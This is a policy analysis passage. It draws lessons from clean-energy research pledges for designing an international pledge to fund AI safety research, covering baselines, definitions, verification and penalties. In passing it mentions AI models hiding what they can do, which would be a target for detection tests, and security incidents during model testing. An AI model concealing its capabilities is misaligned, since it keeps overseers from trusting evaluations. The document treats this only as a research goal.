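Part of the recent growth comes from a change in the European data. The IEA raised its figure for EU spending in 2023 from $2.9 billion to $9.2 billion after the Commission revised its submission. The new figure includes more of the EU's hydrogen research and its full contribution to ITER, the international fusion project. It also includes Innovation Fund awards for factories that make early commercial products, and payments for hydrogen that companies have yet to produce. The IEA acknowledged that these awards and payments differ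 from the research grants that make up most of its database.

The revision probably also explains much of the change in another common measure, public spending on energy research as a share of GDP. *Promising new technologies face market uncertainty in pivotal moment*, the IEA's announcement of the 2025 edition of its innovation report, put the figure for member countries at just over 0.04 percent. A year later the IEA put it at around 0.05 percent and suggested that governments aim for 0.1 percent, the level of 1980. Spain, France, Belgium and Austria averaged at least that much in 2022–24, counting their shares of EU spending. Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom was in the top ten.

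The IEA attributed the end of the growth mainly to the United States, whose federal budget for energy research fell by 8 percent in 2025, and the EU, whose spending had dropped from its 2023 peak. The agency thought both declines might be temporary, because the United States could redirect some money to new priorities and the EU assigns large awards to earlier years once it has signed the final contracts.

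In June 2026, officials were preparing for the next Clean Energy Ministerial, to be held in Riyadh later that year, according to its *2026 CEM Senior Officials’ Meeting Key Takeaways* (2026). The IEA (2026) has announced that it and Germany will host both ministerial meetings in Paris in 2027.

### Which faults the later pledges repaired

| | 2015: doubling | 2021: second phase | 2022: demonstration plants |
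|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Twice the baseline | Current spending, more if possible | $94 billion |
| Deadline | Five years | None | 2026 in the IEA's estimate, 2027 for the EU's share |
| What counts | Each member's choice | Each member's choice | No common rule at the start |
| Reporting | Yearly information on research | Progress on a national pathway | Project data, often without sums |
| Penalty | None | None | None |

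The 2021 statement fixed none of the faults and dropped the numerical target that had made them visible. The demonstration pledge was better defined, because the IEA had a workable test for what counts as a demonstration. But the IEA applied that test too late, after governments had made their promises in their own terms.

A fixed sum also needs no baseline, so no government could make its record look better by declaring a low one. But a fixed sum does not ensure that the money is new. Nearly a quarter of the pledge was probably American money that Congress had already approved.

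Both later pledges were a step back in reporting. Under the doubling pledge, most members had sent the Secretariat a spending total each year, even if it was selective. In 2026, the IEA found that data gaps still prevented an accurate assessment of public funding, especially for loans, guarantees and other non-grant support.

Pledges to build plants may be easier to check than pledges to spend money. In 2022 the cement industry promised ten industrial-scale carbon management projects, and at Busan its representatives reported more than seventy under development, according to the Clean Energy Ministerial. "Under development" can mean very little, but anyone can check whether a plant exists. It is much harder for outsiders to establish a government's share of the cost, as the Council found for 101 of its 178 projects.

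Neither pledge added a consequence for governments that failed to meet it. Members agreed in 2021 to assess the group's progress in 2026, but they attached no conditions to individual governments' spending. The United States could withdraw support from the plants covered by its share of the $94 billion without owing the other signatories anything.

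## What an international pledge to fund AI safety research would have to settle

No group of governments appears to have pledged a set sum for AI safety research, or a set increase in its funding. This research aims to get AI systems to do what people intend, test them for dangerous abilities and keep them under human control. As of December 2026, the closest thing to a joint pledge is about $11 million that several governments and foundations announced in 2024 for one narrow topic. Governments that wanted to go further would face most of the questions that Mission Innovation left to its members in 2015, starting from much smaller budgets.

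### What governments spend

Among governments with published figures, the United Kingdom spends the most. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the country's 2025 Spending Review gave £240 million to the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and funds research. Highways Magazine reported that the review's AI money runs from 2026–27 to 2029–30. If the institute's share covers the same four years, it comes to £60 million a year. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* announced another £120 million for the institute.

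Most of that money pays for the institute's own testing and research. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, an international fund for outside researchers. The fund began in July 2025 with £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. GovCon Exec's *OpenAI, Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project to Strengthen Safe AI Development* converts that to about $36.3 million.

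Canada contributes to the same fund through CIFAR, a research organisation that runs the research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. CIFAR (2026) announced a $1 million commitment, presumably in Canadian dollars, and named four projects that will each receive $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. The four projects brought the programme's total to sixteen.

In the United States, the main civilian body for this work is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the U.S. AI Safety Institute and part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For fiscal 2026, Congress gave NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million of AI money for CAISI, in wording quoted by Federal Budget IQ. Congress therefore set a minimum for NIST's AI work as a whole, much of which concerns general standards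 and measurement, but only a maximum for CAISI, which tests advanced models.

South Korea and Australia have each published a figure for spending on one safety topic, and each figure is less than $2 million a year. The EU, Japan and Singapore also have AI safety bodies, but their joint announcements with other governments in 2024 and 2026 don't include budgets for those bodies. No comparable official figure seems to exist for China, which funds AI research heavily and does not belong to the network of national institutes.

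### The joint sum of 2024

Nine countries and the EU formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024. At its first meeting, in San Francisco, the hosts announced "more than $11 million" for research on synthetic content, such as fake images and voices (NIST fact sheet on the network's launch, 2024).

| Contributor | Announced contribution |
|---|---|
| United States, through its aid agency USAID | $3.8 million in one fiscal year |
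| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years |
| Australia | $1.42 million a year |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million |
| AI Safety Fund (AI companies and charities) | $1 million |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 |

The contributions total $11.3 million if one year of South Korea's funding is counted, and $16.7 million if all four years are. Governments supplied about $7 million of the smaller total. Only part of the American money was for research on synthetic content, because it also funded training and the deployment of AI in poorer countries. Even a list of six contributors mixed yearly sums with one-off grants, and research with other work.

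The members agreed to use the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Research Agenda on Risks from Synthetic Content* as a reference when planning their own work. They set no further targets, and each member remains free to fund none of the research on the agenda.

In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Since then its main product has been guidance on testing models, which members completed around their July 2026 meeting in Seoul. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) mentions no joint research funding in its account of that meeting.

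### Calls for a fixed share

The best-known proposal for a spending target came from 25 researchers, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), they called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1–3 percent of AI publications were about safety. *Science* published the final version in May 2024.

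The proposal has not been adopted. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how an AI company should divide its computing power, lists it among earlier calls and commitments. Public budgets remain far below the proposed level. In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). NIST's $55 million is about 1 percent of that, and CAISI's $10 million is 0.2 percent. The comparison is rough, because the $5 billion may cover several years and pays partly for scientists to use AI.

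In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems more capable than people, as Gan recounts. OpenAI dissolved the team in charge of that research in May 2024. The pledge was also weak as worded, because the 20 percent applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by 2023. If a company's computing power doubled every year, the 2023 amount would be a sixteenth of the total four years later, and 20 percent of it would be 1.25 percent of that total.

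More recent proposals address this by setting a share of current computing power. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants minimum shares for safety research and for customers, according to Gan. These rules would apply to companies, and a regulator would have to enforce them. To apply the same idea to its own budget, a government would first have to decide which spending counts as safety research.

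### What counts as safety research

Mission Innovation let each member define clean energy, and China's total included coal research. "AI safety" can be defined at least as loosely. The list in Bengio and colleagues includes making models honest, understanding their inner workings, reducing bias, testing for dangerous abilities, and defending against cyberattacks and biological threats. Each item can reasonably be counted as safety research, but a government could meet a target based on that list by funding only bias research and cyber defence, with nothing spent on keeping advanced systems under control.

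Britain's October 2026 package shows how much the definition can matter. Under the heading "AI Security", HM Treasury listed four items totalling £415 million. The AI Security Institute gets £120 million, or 29 percent. The rest is £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in computer systems. These three programmes mostly use AI to protect the country from other threats, or protect it from people who misuse AI. They may be good uses of public money, but under a broad enough definition a minister could truthfully report the whole £415 million as new safety spending.

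Relabelling is also easier in AI than in energy, where an outsider can at least tell research on coal boilers from research on solar cells. Much work on AI, such as making a model follow instructions more reliably, makes the model both safer and a better product. Gan notes that safety research is hard to tell apart from research on capability, meaning what a model can do, and that legitimate safety work can advance capability.

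The British and American institutes have both dropped "safety" from their names, and so has the international network, as MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* reported. A pledge that used the word to define what it funds could have nothing left to cover within one budget cycle.

A workable definition would probably list research topics and require a separate spending figure for each, as the IEA does for energy technologies. The list would include research on alignment and control, tests of dangerous abilities, and defences against misuse. AI for general cyber defence or disease surveillance would not count. Dual-purpose work would also need a rule. Governments could count a project only if it states a safety question and publishes an answer, though some results about weapons or hacking are too dangerous to publish.

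A pledge would need to count gifts in kind separately from public spending. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA promised British safety researchers computing worth $250 million over five years, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). That averages $50 million a year, which is more than the total funding of the Alignment Project. But the value depends on how the computing is priced, and none of the money comes from the public budget.

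Governments would need to agree on all this before anyone announces a figure, which they failed to do for the $94 billion demonstration pledge.

### The baseline

Members of Mission Innovation chose their own baselines, and several declared only a fraction of what they already spent. Governments could do the same in a pledge on AI safety research, but the choice of baseline year is a more immediate problem. Budgets are changing so fast that the year chosen can determine whether a government has already met its pledge.

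Suppose Britain had joined a doubling pledge in late 2026 and used the £240 million from the 2025 review as its baseline. The extra £120 million announced in October would have provided half the required increase, if it covers the same period. With a baseline of £360 million, Britain would still have had to add another £360 million. The Dutch government counted existing commitments toward its doubling target when it joined Mission Innovation.

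Using the last completed budget year before negotiations began as the baseline would remove much of the temptation to lower it. An outside body could work out the figure from budget documents, count everything in the agreed categories, and give each government a chance to correct errors. An average over several earlier years, which France and Germany used for energy, would work badly for AI safety because many programmes did not exist three years ago. The average would include years of zero spending and could halve the baseline.

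If a government spends almost nothing on AI safety research, a pledge to double its spending sets a very low target, whichever baseline it uses. Doubling four grants of $165,000 each, for example, would add only $660,000. Such a government could agree to a minimum contribution instead.

### Doubling, a share or a fixed sum

Suppose a government spends $20 million a year on AI safety research, which is 2 percent of the $1 billion spent on all AI research in the country. Over five years, the government doubles its safety budget to $40 million, while national spending on AI research grows to $5 billion. The government has kept its pledge, but the safety share has fallen to 0.8 percent.

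If safety spending grows at a yearly rate *g* and spending on all AI research grows at a rate *a*, safety's starting share *s* of AI research spending becomes *s* × ((1 + *g*)/(1 + *a*))ⁿ after *n* years. Doubling safety spending in five years requires *g* to be 14.9 percent. If spending on all AI research rises fivefold over the same period, *a* is 38 percent. Safety's share falls whenever *a* is larger than *g*, even if the government keeps to its schedule.

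Other rules give very different results for the same country. The table assumes an economy of $2 trillion in the fifth year.

| Rule | Safety budget in year five | Yearly growth needed | Share of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the baseline | $40 million | 15% | 0.8% |
| Pay a fixed $50 million | $50 million | 20% | 1% |
| Keep the share at 2% | $100 million | 38% | 2% |
| Spend 0.01% of GDP | $200 million | 58% | 4% |
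| Spend one-third of AI research money | $1,667 million | 142% | 33% |

A share of AI research spending is the only one of these units that grows with the technology. It also fits the purpose best if the worry is that developers are making AI systems more powerful faster than anyone learns to control them. But total AI research spending is harder to measure than the safety budget. In Britain, £240 million for the institute is 12 percent of the £2 billion that the 2025 review set aside for AI, which also pays for computers, training and the use of AI in public services. The same government later announced £2.5 billion for AI and quantum technologies, according to Public Sector Executive's *Chancellor unveils record investment to secure UK's position as AI world leader*. If all of that were new AI money, the institute's share would be 8 percent, even with its extra £120 million. If the two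 packages overlap, or most of the second goes to quantum computing, the share would be higher.

A government could also move toward a share target by cutting its other AI research. In the example, halving that research would nearly double the safety share without any new safety funding. If the denominator includes company spending, a government could miss its target because a private firm spent more on other AI research.

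Setting the target as a share of GDP avoids these problems, since statistical offices already publish GDP and no ministry can redefine it. It also requires larger increases from countries that have spent little, which a flat doubling did not. But GDP grows by a few percent a year, so a target that looks generous at first could be small compared with spending on AI research by the fifth year.

A fixed sum is the easiest pledge to check and needs no baseline. Negotiators could base each country's sum on its GDP and revise it every two years in line with the growth of AI research. This is less elegant than a pure share, but each government would know what it owed, and outsiders would know whether it had paid.

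### Who checks

Energy researchers could compare Mission Innovation's figures with the IEA's. No international agency seems to collect data on public spending on AI safety research in common categories. Without such an agency, the governments' own reports would be the only evidence of whether they had kept the pledge.

The existing network is an obvious candidate. Its members already employ people who understand the research, and they have issued new guidance on making test results comparable across institutes. According to the AI Security Institute, the Canadian institute has argued for being as open as possible about tests while withholding sensitive details. A spending report could follow the same principle by publishing totals by category and omitting the content of secret projects.

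But the network's members would be checking their own figures, and Britain, the coordinator, would have a stake in the result because it is probably the largest funder. China is outside the group. An independent team could fill some of these gaps from national budget documents, as Zhang and colleagues did for energy research in China and India. The team would need steady funding and the right to publish figures that a government disputes.

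Safety spending is harder to identify at companies. Gan quotes Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, describing its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it moves among research, customers and internal use. Cloud providers can see whether a customer is training or running a model, but not whether the purpose is safety. A pledge that counted company spending would therefore need auditors inside the companies, and governments would be wise to keep such spending out of their own totals until those auditors are in place.

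### Yearly votes and a short deadline

American funding for AI safety depends on the same yearly votes as American energy research. For fiscal 2027 the administration asked Congress for $17.0 million more for AI at NIST, including CAISI, but also asked it to cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole by 14 percent, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. According to NIST, a House bill would cut them slightly further, to $725.4 million.

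Congress had still not settled the matter in late November 2026. A stopgap law that kept agencies running was due to expire on 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would make CAISI harder to abolish, but Congress would still vote on its funding each year.

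Britain's four-year settlement is more secure, and it lets the institute hire people and plan experiments that take more than a year. Long settlements don't guarantee funding, since Australian governments cut an energy agency whose funding was written into law. Still, safety research may gain more from long settlements than energy research does. A doctoral student or a small laboratory can't build a programme on a one-year grant like CIFAR's, which may not be renewed.

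Gan's model suggests that uncertainty about safety research is a poor reason to wait before funding it. In the model, a regulator who commits to a constant safety share before knowing how well safety research works loses little, unless the research also speeds up capability. This addresses a version of the usual argument for short budgets, which is that nobody knows which research will turn out to matter. But the model describes one company under assumed risks, so it is only weak support for a fixed public budget.

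Five years may also be too long. In the scenario that Gan uses, AI advances in 18 months from automating the work of programmers to outperforming the best human experts. A government on a steady five-year path to doubling would have raised its spending by only 23 percent in that time. Gan also finds that early safety research is worth more, because what researchers learn protects against every later danger. If AI develops nearly that fast, a pledge should require most of the increase in the first year or two. Governments could then renew it every two years, which would also let them correct the target.

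### After a miss

Members of Mission Innovation that missed their targets faced no consequences. ITIF proposed expulsion as a remedy, but this would be a weak threat in AI safety because a government would lose little by being removed from the network. Expulsion could also drive out the countries whose participation matters most.

A milder consequence is an automatic public notice. On a fixed date and without a vote, the checking body would publish a list of the governments that had paid, fallen short or failed to report. Failing to report would count as missing the pledge, whereas under Mission Innovation a government that sent no figures was left out of the percentages.

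Penalties involving money put more pressure on governments than publicity does. A government that missed its target could lose a matching payment or its vote on how a joint fund spends its grants. Barring its researchers from applying for grants would be harsher and probably a mistake, since they are not responsible for the budget and the fund would lose good proposals.

None of this would keep a government in the pledge once it had decided to leave. The American share of the 2024 sum came from USAID, which the Trump administration dismantled the following year. A change like that can end a programme regardless of what an international pledge requires, so the pledge's designers should assume that some large contributor will drop out and avoid making other payments depend on that contributor.

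### Whether a loose pledge is worth having

Governments may be unable to agree on most of these terms. They could still sign a text like the 2015 pledge, which set a spending target and a deadline but little else.

Such a pledge would probably do some good. The clean-energy pledge coincided with a jump in spending in large economies, gave officials an argument to use in budget talks, and led several governments to share research figures for the first time. For AI safety, sharing figures may be the most valuable of these benefits, because so few figures exist. An AI safety pledge would also be cheap. A finance ministry that resists a $2 billion increase for energy may well accept $20 million for a subject in the news, and in a field this small that would pay for dozens of projects.

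A pledge could lead ministers and voters to think the problem was being dealt with when it wasn't. Mission Innovation described its members as "on track" when they were far behind. A similar statement about AI safety could do more harm, because governments might let companies release more powerful systems in reliance on research that nobody had done. Relabelling existing research as safety research would make such statements easy to produce. A low target can also limit spending, because a minister who has met it can use that as a reason to refuse requests for more.

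A pledge signed now would also get credit for increases that were coming anyway. Britain added its £120 million without an international pledge. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked growing concern about AI safety to security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models. Fear of accidents may raise spending on AI safety research, as Chinese competition did for clean-energy research, and would make the effect of a pledge just as hard to isolate.

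A loose target is worth having if governments also have to follow strict reporting rules. Publishing spending in common categories would show when a government had relabelled existing work or set a low target, which would answer much of the case against a loose target. If the reporting were loose too, the pledge would draw a little attention but could easily give false comfort, and governments might do better to publish their spending figures without making a pledge.

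### Where the comparison is weak

The clean-energy record is an imperfect guide, mainly because companies play a different part in AI. Governments have long paid for energy research that companies would not do. In AI, a few companies own the most capable models and the computing power to study them, and they do much of the safety research themselves. OpenAI alone supplied £5.6 million (21 percent) of the £27 million in the government-run Alignment Project, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Doubling public money might therefore change total spending less than one company's decision would, and a law requiring companies to do safety research could matter more than either.

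Public money still has a distinct purpose. Companies have an interest in what the research finds, so someone without a product to sell needs to test whether the models are safe. But unlike a solar researcher, a public AI safety researcher may need a company's permission to examine its best model, and a larger budget can't secure that permission by itself.

Public AI safety programmes are also very small compared with clean-energy research. Britain's £60 million a year and all of NIST's $55 million for AI come to about $135 million, less than 1 percent of the $15 billion baseline that Mission Innovation announced. Doubling such a small budget means little, because one new grant round can achieve it and one cancelled programme can undo it, as Chile's energy figures suggest.

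There is little sign yet that AI safety research is running out of good researchers before it runs out of money, as small programmes can. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. At the average grant of £450,000, the other 41 shortlisted projects would have cost about £18 million. This is an upper estimate of how much more the first round could have spent on its shortlist, because reviewers may have rejected some projects on quality. It excludes the 700 proposals that the AI Security Institute turned down earlier.

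The hardest difference to deal with is that AI safety has fewer ways to measure success besides spending, which is a poor measure in both fields. Outsiders could check clean energy's progress against the price of a solar panel, but safety research has no comparable figure. A period without disasters may mean that the research worked or that nothing has gone wrong yet.

### A common fund, matched grants and prizes

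Governments could avoid much of the counting problem by paying into one fund. They would not each need to define safety research, and a missed payment would be obvious. The Alignment Project is a working model. It describes itself as a global fund and offers grants of up to £1 million to researchers in any discipline. Its partners include public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia, as well as companies and charities.

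The Alignment Project's accounts are less clear than a treaty fund's would have to be. When the institute announced the £27 million, it published OpenAI's contribution but not what each of the other partners gave. It also called the £27 million the total available, although the project reports awarding more than that in the first round alone. A larger fund would need to list every contribution, report cash separately from computing, and keep company donors out of decisions about research on their own products.

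A common fund doesn't guarantee new money either, because a government could pay in $10 million and cut its national programme by the same amount. The body that checks the pledge would still have to follow national budgets, though rough figures would be enough to detect a large cut.

Matched grants would give governments an incentive to keep their pledges. Suppose several wealthy governments set aside $50 million and offer a dollar for every new dollar that another government spends on approved safety research. If the others take up the whole offer, $100 million reaches researchers. A government that withholds $10 million also loses the matching $10 million for its laboratories, without anyone having to accuse it or vote on a penalty. The scheme would still need an agreed baseline to determine which spending is new. It would also favour governments that can afford to pay first, unless poorer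 countries received two or three dollars for each of their own.

Under both approaches, governments still pay for effort. Bengio and colleagues suggested that governments also use prizes and advance market commitments, in which a buyer promises in advance to pay for a product that meets a set standard. The government then pays only for a result, regardless of whose budget funded the research. This could suit well-defined tools, such as a test that reliably detects when a model is hiding what it can do. It would not suit the basic question of how to control systems more capable than their makers, because nobody can yet write the standard that a solution would have to meet.

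Verification research could be a good first project for a common fund. It develops ways to check claims about how companies have built and tested their AI systems, and all governments would need such checks before they could trust each other's promises about AI. In October 2026 Britain promised to support this work and to give details in the coming months (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026), but it has not yet named a sum. Other governments could offer to match the sum once Britain names it.
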